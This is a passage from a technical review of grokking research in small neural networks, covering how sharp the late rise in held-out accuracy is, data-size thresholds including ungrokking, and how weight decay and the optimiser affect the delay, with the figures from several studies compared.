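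Truong shows that the rank when held-out accuracy reaches 90% can be far from its final value. In small multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) trained on addition and multiplication modulo 59, it was three to five times as high. Truong fixed the total size of the weights at a different level in each group of runs. At two neighbouring levels, the ranks were about 46 and 48 at the 90% mark, but after 200,000 steps the first was still 42 and the second had fallen to 12.

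The median lag between generalisation and the end of this compression was 17,000 steps for multiplication and 18,000 for addition, about as long as the networks had taken to generalise. The lag depends on how close the rank must be to its final value for compression to count as complete, but it was at least 10,000 steps under every tolerance Truong tried. In *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, compression also followed the 95% mark by an average of 6,300 steps on one task and 6,700 on another, and it came later in all 15 seeds on both tasks.

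The architecture affects how much compression is left to do. Truong calculated the share already complete at the 90% mark:

(starting rank − rank at the 90% mark) / (starting rank − final rank).

This was 0.87 in a transformer without LayerNorm, a common step that rescales a network's internal signals to a standard size. Adding LayerNorm alone reduced it to 0.25. It was 0.66 in an MLP. Truong used few seeds here and cautions that the sizes of these effects are uncertain. In a larger set of transformer runs, the rank at the 90% mark was only 1.3 to 1.5 times its final value.

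### Fitting a curve to the rise

Miller, Gleeson and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Sharpness in Grokking*, replace the choice of cutoff with a fitted curve. They fit the same S-shaped function to training accuracy and held-out accuracy:

accuracy at time t = a · Erf(s(t − t\*)) + b.

Erf, the error function, rises smoothly from −1 to 1. The constants a and b rescale it to run from chance accuracy to full accuracy. The curve is halfway up at time t\*, and a larger s makes it steeper. Because the fit uses the whole rise, one noisy measurement has little effect on it. A poor fit suggests that the method does not suit the data.

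The fits give one measure of the gap and two of sharpness:

- **Relative gap:** (t\* for held-out data − t\* for training data) / t\* for training data.
- **Relative sharpness:** s for held-out data / s for training data.
- **Absolute sharpness:** the steepest slope of the held-out curve, 2as/√π.

Miller and colleagues applied these measures to two models. One was a linear model learning to imitate another linear model, in which they varied the number of inputs per training example. The other was a two-layer network trained to tell whether a string of bits contained an odd or even number of ones, in which they lengthened the delay by adding irrelevant random bits. In both models, relative and absolute sharpness fell as the relative gap grew.

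The only explanation offered is tentative. In the network, a slow pressure towards simpler solutions may control the late rises, while a faster pressure to fit the data controls the early ones. The linear model had no regularisation, so this explanation does not work for it. The method is also hard to apply when a network learns its training data almost at once, as many do on modular addition, because that leaves hardly any training curve to fit.

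A rise that is gentler in this sense can still take up a smaller share of the gap. On the fitted curve, going from 10% to 90% of the full rise takes about 1.8/s steps. If the gap becomes ten times as long and s for the held-out data falls to a fifth, the rise lasts five times as long but takes up half as large a share of the gap. The rise is then less sharp when measured by slope but sharper when measured relative to the gap.

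Clauw, Stramaglia and Marinazzo (2024), in *Information-Theoretic Progress Measures reveal Grokking is an Emergent Phase Transition*, saw the same link between short gaps and steep rises when they changed weight decay. They trained a two-layer network on 40% of the addition table modulo 97, using five seeds. A weight decay of 2 gave a shorter gap and a sharper rise than a low weight decay, which they give as 0.01 in one place and 0.1 in others.

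Clauw and colleagues judged the sharpness of the rise from the plot and did not measure it. Stronger weight decay may simply have sped up the whole process, which would shorten the wait and steepen the rise without changing their relative lengths. To show that the rise became sharper in any other sense, they would need to compare its length with that of the wait at each weight decay setting.

### What "sharp" can mean

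Some researchers use "sharp" in a stronger sense, to mean a phase transition like those in physics. Such a transition looks rounded in a small physical system and gets steeper as the system grows, so testing for one requires systems of several sizes. Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of test in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, using the modulus p as the size and tracking structure in the network's internal representation. Their data favoured a transition over a smooth change by 16.8 points on the Akaike information criterion, which rewards a good fit and penalises extra parameters. A difference above 10 usually counts as strong evidence. They could not determine the type of transition, and because their test measured how behaviour changes with p, it does not show how steep the rise is in a single run.

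A single run can reasonably be called "sharp" if the rise in held-out accuracy, or in another named quantity, takes far fewer steps than the wait before it, counted on a linear scale. The division run does not clearly qualify, because its rise may have lasted much longer than its wait. In Nanda and colleagues' run, the drop in held-out loss lasted 4,600 epochs, a little over half as long as the 8,000-epoch plateau. Even in a run that qualifies, the model may have learned gradually, so "sharp" should describe only the curve.

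## Experiments that vary the amount of training data

Grokking happens only when the amount of training data lies between two boundaries, and the claim that it needs a minimum amount of data conflates them. Below the lower boundary, a network fits its training data but never generalises. Above the upper one, training and held-out accuracy rise together, so generalisation isn't delayed. Zhu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective*, call the three ranges data insufficiency, sufficiency and surplus.

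A single run can show training and test accuracy rising together at a given amount of data. The lower boundary, below which a network never generalises, is much harder to establish, because a network that has not generalised by the end of a run might have done so with more training.

### How a training budget can look like a minimum

Suppose a network needs 20,000 steps to generalize when trained on 30% of the table, and each further 1% removed increases the number of steps by 45%, no matter how much has already been removed. That is about the rate Power and colleagues measured on S5.

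| Training fraction | Steps needed |
|---|---|
| 30% | 20,000 |
| 25% | 128,000 |
| 20% | 822,000 |
| 15% | 5.3 million |

This network seems to need 26% of the table if training stops after 100,000 steps, and 20% if it stops after a million. Neither figure is a true minimum, because the network would generalise at any of these fractions if it trained for long enough. A true minimum exists only if the time needed to generalise becomes infinite at some fraction above zero.

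The time to generalise can also grow less steeply as the training fraction shrinks. Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, trained plain networks with two hidden layers on addition and division, using 30%, 50%, 70% or 97% of the table. In the fitted formula, the time to generalise is proportional to D^(−2.04), where D is the training fraction. By this formula, going from 30% to 25% would multiply the time by only 1.45, although 25% lies outside the range tested.

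Differences in network and method may each explain part of the gap between the two results. Most of Kataria's training fractions are large, and the time to generalise may change slowly in that range. The fit also leaves out 59 runs that had not generalised by step 150,000. If many of those runs had little training data, excluding them made the curve too flat.

### A reason to expect a true minimum

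Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, argue that there should be a real lower boundary on the amount of training data, at least with weight decay. In their account, the network contains two circuits, or internal mechanisms, one that memorises the training examples and one that applies the rule. A circuit is more efficient if it produces equally large outputs with smaller weights. Cross-entropy rewards larger outputs and weight decay penalises larger weights, so prolonged training should favour the more efficient circuit.

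The rule is equally efficient for any number of training examples, but memorising becomes less efficient with each example added. Memorising is therefore the more efficient of the two on very small datasets, until the number of examples reaches the critical dataset size, where they are equally efficient. Beyond that size, the rule is more efficient.

A delay also requires the network to learn the memorising circuit faster than the generalising one. Varma and colleagues checked this in a small simulation, where training adjusted the strengths of two ready-made lookup tables. Test loss fell late when the generalising table was more efficient but slower to learn. It fell immediately when both tables were learned equally fast, and never fell when the generalising table was less efficient.

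They then tested the theory on a one-layer transformer learning addition modulo 113, which has 12,769 pairs. They isolated memorisation by training networks on random answers, and isolated the rule by training on large datasets and keeping the networks whose outputs came almost entirely from the wave method that Nanda and colleagues had described. As the dataset grew, the memorising networks needed larger weights to produce the same outputs, but the generalising networks did not. Results for both kinds varied a lot between random seeds.

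The theory also predicts that a network that has learned the rule should go back to memorising if it continues training on fewer examples than the critical size. Varma and colleagues call this ungrokking, and nobody had reported it before. They trained networks to 100% accuracy on the whole table, then continued with only a small part of it. As that part shrank, final held-out accuracy dropped sharply from near 100% to near zero. The drop came at the same size for every strength of weight decay, as predicted, because weight decay affects both circuits alike. They also saw ungrokking on other arithmetic and S5 tasks, and on most of those weight decay did not change where the drop came either.

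This is the best available evidence for a true lower boundary, because stopping training too early can't explain it. These networks start with the rule and lose it, and longer training could only increase the number that do.

The other new prediction was semi-grokking, a late rise that stops at middling accuracy because the two circuits are evenly matched. Varma and colleagues trained ten seeds at each of 20 training-set sizes between 1,500 and 2,050 pairs, or 12% to 16% of the table. At least six of the 200 runs ended at middling accuracy. This is weaker support for the theory, because the theory also allowed one circuit to dominate. One run with 1,532 pairs reached about 55% at epoch 8 million, stayed there for 10 million epochs and then rose to 100%. Varma and colleagues guess that many of the runs that ended halfway would have done the same with more training.

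The critical size depends on how the network starts. A network trained from scratch reached about 70% accuracy with roughly 2,000 pairs, while networks that started with the rule kept that accuracy with only 800 to 1,000. Varma and colleagues conclude that a single critical size is an "oversimplified concept". Networks that started with the rule also ended with lower training loss than networks that started from random weights, so the randomly started networks had missed a better solution. Most experiments measure how much data a network needs to find the rule, which differs from how much it needs to keep it.

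The theory also depends on weight decay, which the well-known division run did not use. Varma and colleagues suggest that training without weight decay also favors efficient circuits, though more weakly, but they did not test this.

### How the lower boundary moves with the task

Ootani measured how often a very small transformer succeeds at different levels of coverage. The inputs were four digits from 0 to 9, so the full table had 10,000 entries. As before, a run could succeed without delay, so these results concern only the lower boundary.

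| Task | 5% | 10% | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ab + cd, modulo 7 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| ab + cd, modulo 9 | – | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| ab + cd, modulo 10 | – | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| (a + b)(c + d), modulo 10 | – | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The threshold is near 10% of the table for modulo 7 and somewhere between 20% and 40% for modulo 10. A later test with ten seeds narrows the modulo-10 range. The two modulo-10 tasks succeeded in four and three runs out of ten with 20% of the table, and in ten and nine with 30%. For modulo 8, both formulas succeeded in every run at 20%. Ootani concludes that the number of possible answers matters much more than the formula.

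The experiment does not separate two effects of a smaller modulus, which reduces both the number of possible answers and the number of different problems to learn. Modulo 7, the digits 7, 8 and 9 behave like 0, 1 and 2, so the 10,000 inputs amount to 7⁴ = 2,401 different problems, whereas modulo 10 they are all different. Ootani also limited training by epochs, so a run with 40% of the table could take four times as many steps as one with 10%. Some of the failures at low coverage may therefore be due to less training.

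To check whether the size of the table explained the pattern, Ootani repeated the sweep on ab + c, which has only 1,000 possible inputs. When the training set covered 60% of them, all runs succeeded for moduli from 5 to 8, half succeeded for 9 and 30% for 10. The order of difficulty stayed the same, but runs needed a much larger fraction of the table. For modulus 10, training on 30% of the larger table was enough for nearly every run to succeed, but 60% of the smaller table was not.

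Near the threshold, even the order did not hold. With 30% coverage of the smaller table, all ten runs modulo 6 succeeded and all ten modulo 5 failed. Ootani attributes this to 5 dividing 10 evenly, which gives the inputs extra structure. But modulo 5, each input has seven exact equivalents among the 1,000, which should make the task easier, so the failure is still puzzling.

Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the Solution-Set Structure of Grokking on Latin Squares*, measured the threshold for plain addition at four table sizes. They raised coverage in 1% increments and recorded the smallest fraction at which the runs for all five seeds reached 100% accuracy on held-out pairs within 80,000 training steps.

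| Modulus | 47 | 79 | 113 | 211 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fraction | 33% | 25% | 23% | 20% |
| Training pairs | 728 | 1,560 | 2,936 | 8,904 |

The required fraction of pairs falls as the table grows, but the required number rises twelvefold. These thresholds also depend on the budget and on the requirement that all five seeds be perfect, so a looser requirement would lower them.

There may be no fixed minimum fraction of the table that a network must see to generalise. Gu and colleagues proved that, for addition and any operation with similar algebraic structure, a network can train on any fixed share of the table and every solution with the smallest possible weights will generalise almost perfectly, provided the table is large enough. The proof describes an idealised end of training, which real runs may not reach.

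The table's contents matter at least as much as its size. Gu and colleagues also built 64 × 64 tables by combining regular parts with an irregular one. One combined three binary sums with an irregular 8 × 8 table, and another combined two binary sums with an irregular 16 × 16 table.

| Irregular part | 20% coverage | 30% coverage | 40% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × 8 | 2% | 88% | 98.5% |
| 16 × 16 | 0.2% | 2% | 38% |

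These are median held-out accuracies over four runs. At 30% coverage, each entry of the 16 × 16 table appears about five times in the training data, so the data contained nearly all the information needed, but the networks did not learn to combine it in the training allowed. With 20% of the first table, they got one of the yes-or-no parts right 95% of the time but almost never got the whole answer right. Networks can therefore begin to generalise with less than the smallest amount of data at which they learn the full answer.

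### Facts, and what "amount of data" means

In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) reported the only result in Bertolotti and Cazzola's survey that counts against a benefit from more data. They generated random facts about invented entities and trained transformers to combine two basic facts, such as who someone's wife is and when she was born, into an inferred one. They included all the basic facts and some of the inferred ones in the training data, and tested whether the transformers could complete the remaining inferred facts.

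With 2,000 entities and 7.2 inferred facts per basic fact, the model fitted its training data at about step 14,000, when test accuracy was no higher than 9.2%. Test accuracy became almost perfect after roughly 50 times as many steps. It rose much faster when the ratio of inferred to basic facts was higher. At a ratio of 18, it reached 96.7% before the model had finished fitting the training data.

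Wang and colleagues then kept the ratio at 9 and added entities, which enlarged the dataset without changing its composition. The gap between the training and test curves, measured in epochs, hardly changed. They argue that earlier work should have described a critical data distribution rather than a critical data size.

This corrects the wording of the claim more than its substance. Each entity has 20 relations, 95% of which are available for these inferences, so each basic fact can begin about 19 inferred ones. The ratio divided by 19 is therefore roughly the share of all possible inferred facts that the model sees:

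| Ratio | Approximate coverage |
|---|---|
| 3.6 | 19% |
| 7.2 | 38% |
| 9 | 47% |
| 18 | 95% |

The ratio measures the same thing as the training fraction. Wang and colleagues varied it separately from the number of examples, which is impossible with a table of fixed size, and found that the fraction mattered. A bigger dataset has more steps per epoch, though, so a constant gap in epochs means a longer delay in steps.

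Their explanation follows the efficiency argument. With N basic facts and a ratio of φ, a model that memorises everything stores N(1 + φ) facts. A model that chains facts stores at most 2N, because it may need a second copy of each basic fact for the second step. Raising φ therefore increases the number of facts a memorising model must store but leaves the number for a chaining model almost unchanged, while adding entities increases both in proportion.

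Enlarging the addition table has a different effect from adding entities, as Gu and colleagues' thresholds show. One likely reason is that, at a fixed training fraction, a larger table includes each number in more training equations, whereas each new entity adds 20 facts to learn and provides little evidence about the existing entities.

*Grokking in the Wild* (2025) reports slow generalisation at a ratio of about 3.6 and fast generalisation at ratios up to 18, but describes these figures as approximate and dependent on the architecture. Because models still generalise slowly at 3.6, the minimum ratio for generalisation may be well below that.

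### Where the delay disappears

The upper boundary depends on how long a model takes to memorise the data as well as how long it takes to learn the rule. Song and Ye measured these times separately by training transformers on half of the division table, and then on random answers containing the same amount of information. Small transformers learned the rule before they could have memorised the data, even when they had ample capacity to do so, and showed no delay. The delay became consistent across seeds at roughly the model size at which the two times were equal.

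Their formula for memorisation time shows why a bigger table can remove the delay:

epochs to memorise ≈ 12.07 × exp(11.11 f),

where f is the information in the training answers divided by the model's estimated capacity. For a model with 500,000 parameters, half the division table takes about 41 epochs to memorise at p = 113 and about 860 at p = 199. From results for primes up to 139, Song and Ye predicted that no model size would show a consistent delay above about p = 168, which fits their failure to find one at 197 and 199. The training fraction was 50% throughout, so the upper boundary cannot be a fixed fraction either. Zhu and colleagues found that larger language models needed more data to generalise, which makes sense if larger models also memorise faster.

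Other settings can bring the delay back. In *Grokking vs. Learning* (2025), whether networks trained on 70% of an addition table showed a delay depended only on the scale of their starting weights.

More training data can remove the delay between fitting the training set and generalising, yet still slow generalisation. In *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization*, Lee and No (2026) trained small transformers to fill in the score table that a standard method uses to compare two short DNA sequences. The models generalised in the fewest steps with an intermediate amount of data. With more data, training and held-out accuracy rose close together but later. On three-digit multiplication, extra data helped at first and then made little difference.

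According to So and colleagues, part of the slowdown occurs because small samples contain accidental patterns, such as one output being slightly too common, that help the network start learning but fade as the sample grows. In a simpler task, deliberately adding such patterns sped up generalisation on an unbiased test set. Their averages leave out runs that did not succeed within 50,000 steps, so the exact amount of data at which learning is fastest is uncertain.

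### Why one study's fraction does not fit another

Three studies found delayed generalisation in networks trained on 30% to 50% of a modular arithmetic table, although Manir and Rupa write that they used 20% of the addition table modulo 97 because larger fractions remove the delay. Gu and colleagues trained on 30% of relabelled versions of the same table, and their networks generalised only after a clear delay, late in a rise centred between steps 13,000 and 21,000. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) reports grokking on modular arithmetic at 30%, 31% and 33%, with longer delays at the smaller fractions. Power and colleagues used half the table in their division run, and the delay lasted nearly a million steps.

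Part of the disagreement may come from how the networks represent their inputs. Manir and Rupa's plain network cannot distinguish (a, b) from (b, a), so a random 20% of the ordered pairs includes at least one version of 1 − 0.8² = 36% of the sums of two different numbers. Gu and colleagues' network uses separate vectors for the two positions, so it does distinguish the two orders. Manir and Rupa's 20% therefore covers a larger share of the inputs their network can distinguish than Gu and colleagues' 30% does for theirs.

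The direction of the effect is much more dependable than any of these numbers. In modular arithmetic, both transformers and plain networks generalised earlier when they were trained on a larger share of the possible examples, and Wang and colleagues found the same for chained facts. In most of these setups, the delay also shrank or vanished with ample data, provided the other settings stayed fixed. Given the evidence from ungrokking, there is probably a true minimum amount of data when weight decay is used, but it depends on the task, the size of the table, the network and the starting weights. A claim that grokking needs 20% or 30% of the data therefore holds only for the setup that produced it.

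## Experiments that vary the strength of weight decay

Stronger weight decay usually makes a network grok sooner, up to a point. Beyond that point, the network groks later or fails even to fit its training data. Because decay shrinks weights at a known rate, doubling the decay should halve the delay before grokking. Several groups have tested this prediction by repeating the same training at many strengths of decay.

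### Why decay should set a clock

With decoupled decay, each step multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ, apart from what the gradient does. Here λ is the decay strength and η is the learning rate, written α in the earlier formula for SGD. If a weight receives no gradient, the share of it left after n steps is

(1 − ηλ)ⁿ ≈ exp(−ηλn).

Such a weight shrinks to 37% of its size in 1/(ηλ) steps, which gives a natural unit of time. With a learning rate of 0.001, this unit is 1,000 steps at a weight decay of 1 and 10,000 steps at a weight decay of 0.1.

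Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, used this to explain the delay. They argue that a network can fit its training data at almost any large total weight size, but generalises only near one particular size. If the weights are larger than that, the network fits the data first. The training loss is then close to zero and hardly moves the weights, so the network has to wait for decay to shrink them. If w₀ is the size at the start of the wait and w₁ is the size at which the network generalises,

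steps to generalise ≈ ln(w₀ / w₁) / (ηλ).

Shrinking the weights to a tenth of their size takes ln 10, or about 2.3, units at any strength of decay, but stronger decay makes each unit shorter. Liu and colleagues first tested the formula on a small network that learned to imitate another network, starting from weights twice the normal size. For weight decays from 0.03 to 1, the time to reach 95% accuracy on the test data was inversely proportional to the decay, while the time to reach 95% on the training data did not depend on it.

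### Momentum speeds up coupled decay

The unit is shorter if the optimiser uses momentum and decay is coupled, meaning that it acts through the gradient. With momentum, each step includes a fraction β of the previous step, so a steady pull builds up to 1 + β + β² + … = 1/(1 − β) times its strength, which is ten times for the common value β = 0.9. This build-up strengthens coupled decay but not decoupled decay. In *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, Kim (2026) derives a unit of (1 − β)/(ηλ) steps for coupled decay and 1/(ηλ) steps for decoupled decay. Without momentum, β is zero and the two units are the same.

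Kim proves this for models that are linear in their weights and use squared error. In such a model, some changes to the weights alter the outputs on unseen inputs but not on the training data. The training loss has zero gradient in these directions, so only weight decay shrinks that part of the weights. The error that this part causes on unseen inputs can then fade slowly while the training loss stays flat. The formula is an approximation for weak decay, where ηλ is much smaller than (1 − β)².

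Kim also tried the formula on a two-layer network learning addition modulo 17, with 27 combinations of learning rate, decay and momentum. The time to reach 90% held-out accuracy was almost exactly proportional to the predicted unit, with a fitted exponent of 1.01. The unit varied 60-fold, but the weight decay varied only threefold. All runs used the same seed, and the fit excludes runs that did not reach 90% in time. Kim used only coupled decay on this network, and the theory does not cover Adam.

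Weight decay is easier to compare across optimisers when it is expressed as the fraction by which it shrinks the weights per step. Manir and Rupa found that the best weight decay was 0.001 for a plain network trained with SGD and 5 for a transformer trained with AdamW. They attribute this 5,000-fold gap to the way AdamW rescales gradients. But their SGD runs had a learning rate 30 times as high, which strengthened the decay by the same factor. Their momentum of 0.9 strengthened it another tenfold if the decay was added to the gradient, as it is in standard SGD software. On that assumption, decay shrank the plain network's weights by 0.03% per step and the transformer's by 0.5%, a gap of about 17-fold.

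### Sweeps with SGD

In Manir and Rupa's SGD sweep, the timing of grokking closely matches the timescale set by weight decay. They trained a four-layer network on 20% of the addition table modulo 97, with three seeds at each strength of decay and a limit of 400,000 steps. The units below assume coupled decay.

| Weight decay | One unit, in steps | Seeds that grokked | Mean delay, in steps | Mean delay, in units |
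|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 333,000 | 0 of 3 | – | – |
| 0.00005 | 66,700 | 1 of 3 | 388,000 | 5.8 |
| 0.0001 | 33,300 | 3 of 3 | 220,000 | 6.6 |
| 0.0005 | 6,670 | 3 of 3 | 45,333 | 6.8 |
| 0.001 | 3,330 | 3 of 3 | 25,333 | 7.6 |
| 0.002 | 1,670 | 0 of 3 | – | – |

The delay stays between about 6 and 8 units while weight decay changes 20-fold. The runs that failed with weak weight decay therefore probably stopped too soon. The limit of 400,000 steps was equivalent to only 6 units at a weight decay of 0.00005, and 1.2 units at 0.00001.

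The failures at the strong end are different, because at a weight decay of 0.002 no network fitted its training data within 60,000 steps. Those steps amount to 36 units, so more training would probably not have helped. The best value in the sweep was only half of 0.002.

The clock predicts how the delay changes with weight decay, but not how long the delay lasts. Decay alone would shrink weights about 700-fold in 6.6 units. In two runs of this network that Manir and Rupa tracked, the typical weight shrank only about ninefold between the start and grokking, which decay alone would achieve in 2.2 units. The training gradient must have counteracted the decay for much of that time.

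The delay in a single run can also be far from the typical number of units. For the two-layer network in Manir and Rupa's depth experiment, one unit was 5,000 steps, and the delays ranged from 4 units to about 80 or more. Its weight decay was 0.002, the value that stopped the four-layer network from learning, but its learning rate was a third of the four-layer network's.

Pracher and colleagues trained 7,560 small networks on addition modulo 23, one for each combination of 84 learning rates (η) and 90 strengths of weight decay (λ). All had the same starting weights and trained for 24,000 steps using SGD without momentum, so one unit of time was 1/(ηλ) steps. At weak decay, the border between networks that had only memorised and networks that had grokked lay near ηλ = 0.00011, where 24,000 steps are about 2.6 units. A network with weaker decay could still grok within the 24,000 steps if its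 learning rate was higher.

Halving the weight decay (λ) required about 2.25 times the learning rate (η) to stay on the border, rather than the doubling expected if the border depended only on the product ηλ. Among the networks that grokked, the time at which held-out accuracy began to rise was roughly proportional to 1/(ηλ). A smaller map of 1,890 transformers looked similar, and the time they took to reach 80% held-out accuracy was also roughly proportional to 1/(ηλ).

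Pracher and colleagues also explain why too much decay prevents grokking. Decay keeps the network's outputs slightly short of their targets, and the remaining error strengthens the patterns the task requires. But decay also weakens those patterns directly, and above some strength they can no longer grow enough for the network to generalise. Pracher and colleagues estimate that networks stop generalising at a weight decay of about 0.0007 and stop fitting their training data at about 0.0008. Both values come from fitting the theory to the map, so the map does not test them independently.

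### Sweeps with AdamW

The evidence from AdamW is more mixed. Liu and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the addition table modulo 113. The time to generalise was inversely proportional to the weight decay over about two orders of magnitude. Some seeds consistently took longer than others, but the inverse relationship held for each seed. The formula predicts this if the seed affects how far the weights have to shrink.

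On MNIST, the rule held only for weight decays between about 0.1 and 1. To get any delay on this dataset, Liu and colleagues had trained on only 1,000 images and multiplied the starting weights by nine. Stronger decay seemed to interfere with training. With weaker decay, the networks generalised sooner than the rule predicts, perhaps because training itself has a regularising effect. Such an effect might also help some networks generalise without any weight decay.

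Two other studies trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 97, both with AdamW and a learning rate of 0.001. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* reports the step at which held-out accuracy first passed 99%, while Manir and Rupa measure the delay from when the network fitted its training data. The table gives mean times in steps, with clock units in brackets.

| Weight decay | *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*: seeds | Grokking step | Manir and Rupa: seeds | Delay |
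|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 of 10 | – | 0 of 3 | – |
| 0.1 | 10 of 10 | 12,700 (1.3) | 3 of 3 | 202,667 (20) |
| 0.3 | 10 of 10 | 4,900 (1.5) | – | – |
| 0.5 | 10 of 10 | 3,150 (1.6) | 3 of 3 | 35,333 (18) |
| 1 | 10 of 10 | 2,100 (2.1) | 3 of 3 | 44,000 (44) |
| 2 | 3 of 10 | 43,667 (87) | 3 of 3 | 65,333 (131) |
| 5 | 0 of 10 | – | 3 of 3 | 24,000 (120) |

The failures at a weight decay of 0.01 are again little evidence that decay was too weak for grokking. One unit at that setting is 100,000 steps. The runs in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* lasted 15,000 steps, or 0.15 units, and Manir and Rupa's lasted four units.

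In *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, raising weight decay tenfold, from 0.1 to 1, made grokking only six times as fast. The paper attributes the shortfall to a change in how far the weights have to shrink, but its own formula predicts a speed-up of about 8.5 times even with that change. A simpler explanation is that the reported times include the steps the network takes to fit its training data, which stronger decay does not reduce. The paper's other figures imply that the delay between fitting the training data and grokking fell from about 12,000 steps to about 1,000, slightly more than tenfold.

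The length of the delay between memorisation and grokking is also consistent with the rate at which weight decay shrinks the weights. At a weight decay of 1, the total size of the weights fell by a factor of about 3.2 between memorisation and the period after grokking. Weight decay alone would take about 1,150 steps to shrink them that much.

In Manir and Rupa's transformer, the delay was roughly inversely proportional to weight decay only when decay was weak. Increasing decay fivefold, from 0.1 to 0.5, cut the delay nearly sixfold, but increasing it further brought no consistent improvement. In one run at a weight decay of 1, the typical weight had shrunk to a fifth of its starting size by the time the network grokked. Decay alone could have shrunk the weights this much in 1,600 steps, but the delay was 58,000 steps. Something other than the time needed to shrink the weights was therefore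 delaying grokking in this network, which may explain why stronger decay didn't consistently help. The cause may be the small training set, since Manir and Rupa used 20% of the table and the other study used 50%.

With AdamW, the learning rate does not simply substitute for weight decay. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* also tested learning rates from 0.002 down to 0.0001 at a weight decay of 1. According to the clock, grokking should take 20 times as long at the lowest rate as at the highest. It took about 120 times as long, rising from 840 steps to 100,350, or from 1.7 to 10 units on the clock. The paper presents this as support for the clock because a straight line fits the times well (R² = 0.92), but that line gives negative grokking times at the two highest learning rates.

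In Ootani's runs on addition modulo 10, the success rate rose from 20% without weight decay to 90% at a weight decay of 0.1, then fell to 0% at 1. The 27% reported for 0.01 cannot come from the ten seeds listed, so it probably comes from a larger set of runs.

With Ootani's learning rate of 0.003 and a weight decay of 0.01, the usual training limit was about 0.2 units on the clock. Decay alone could have shrunk the weights by no more than 20% in that time, which helps explain why the success rate was close to the rate without decay. The limit was about two units at a weight decay of 0.1 and about 20 at 1. At 1, however, the best held-out accuracy averaged only 2%, well below the 10% expected from guessing a digit, which looks like a failure to learn the task rather than a long delay.

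### The conflict at a weight decay of 5

The two AdamW studies contradict each other most directly at a weight decay of 5, where every network grokked in one study and none did in the other. Both used the same task, optimiser and learning rate, but much else differed.

| | Manir and Rupa | *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* |
|---|---|---|
| Seeds that grokked | 3 of 3 | 0 of 10 |
| Width of the transformer | 512 | 128 |
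| Width of its feed-forward layer | 2,048 | 512 |
| Share of the table used for training | 20% | 50% |
| Training pairs | 1,882 | about 4,700 |
| Pairs per step | all | 512 |
| Step limit | 400,000 | usually 50,000 |

The step limit may explain much of the smaller disagreement at a weight decay of 2. The three runs that grokked in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* took 43,667 steps on average, close to the usual limit, so some of the other seven might have grokked with more steps. Manir and Rupa's networks took even longer on average, but their step limit was eight times as high.

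At a weight decay of 5, the step limit is not enough to explain the conflict, because all three networks in Manir and Rupa's sweep grokked in under 50,000 steps. The other study's networks probably never memorised the training data. That study reports no weight size at memorisation for this setting, and it attributes failures at strong decay to networks that cannot reach a memorised state with large weights.

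AdamW's update rule suggests why width could matter. Adam moves each weight by roughly η per step at most, however large the gradient is, while decay shrinks it by ηλ times its size. The two balance when the weight is about 1/λ, so at a weight decay of 5 a weight can hardly grow beyond 0.2. A wider network can still produce large outputs by adding up more small contributions. Manir and Rupa's network was four times as wide and had fewer than half as many pairs to fit. Both differences should help it tolerate strong decay, but neither study varied them one at a time, so the cause of the conflict remains unknown.

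### An optimum chosen from three seeds

The advantage Manir and Rupa report for a weight decay of 5 also disappeared with five seeds instead of three. They chose 5 as the best weight decay for the transformer because it had the shortest mean delay in the sweep, 24,000 steps with three seeds. With five seeds, the mean was 50,800 steps at a weight decay of 5 and also at a weight decay of 1. Manir and Rupa still describe a weight decay of 1 as 1.83 times slower than the optimum, a ratio that comes from the three-seed means.

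When several noisy averages are compared, the setting with the best one is likely to have had lucky seeds, so its advantage tends to shrink or disappear when the experiment is repeated. The best weight decay for SGD was much more reproducible. Its mean delay was 25,333 steps with three seeds and 26,800 with five, compared with 45,600 for five seeds at half the decay. The standard deviations were only about 6,000 steps, so stronger decay clearly shortened the delay for SGD.

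### The working range

The range of decay strengths that works differs greatly between setups. Zhou, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *NeuralGrok*, trained transformers on half the table for several operations modulo 97. With a weight decay of 0.001, a two-layer transformer learned addition in 1,650 steps, although its test accuracy later swung between nearly 100% and under 5%. At 0.01, the network neither memorised nor generalised. In the two AdamW sweeps on addition, networks at 0.01 memorised easily, but the decay was too weak to produce grokking in the time allowed.

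Coupled decay might explain this. If Zhou and colleagues used it with Adam, even a small λ could have strongly affected weights with small gradients.

The weakest decay that produces grokking depends heavily on the training budget, because weaker decay takes more steps to act. The strongest is more often a real limit, beyond which the network can no longer fit its data. Between these two values, stronger decay shortened the delay with SGD and AdamW, in both plain networks and transformers. The delay was close to inversely proportional to decay in Manir and Rupa's SGD sweep and in two of the three AdamW transformers. A value of λ from one study is therefore a poor guide for another unless the learning rate, momentum and type of decay also match, and even then a different width or training fraction may move the upper limit.

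## Experiments that remove weight decay

Some networks grok without weight decay, which would be impossible if the wait before grokking were always inversely proportional to weight decay. The network in Power and colleagues' division run generalised without it, and several groups have since seen the same in other networks. But Nanda and colleagues later found that their transformers needed weight decay or another regulariser to generalise on modular addition, and they concluded that grokking requires both regularisation and limited data.

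The evidence that regularisation is necessary comes from a narrow set of runs. Nanda and colleagues show one run of their usual one-layer transformer without weight decay, which they describe as typical, and it failed to generalise. Its held-out loss never fell, and its excluded loss never rose, which suggests that the network was not developing the wave method even in ways the held-out loss would miss. When they replaced weight decay with dropout, networks with dropout rates of 0.2 and 0.5 did generalise, though apparently much more slowly, so this setup needed some regularisation but not weight decay specifically.

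### Grokking with plain gradient descent

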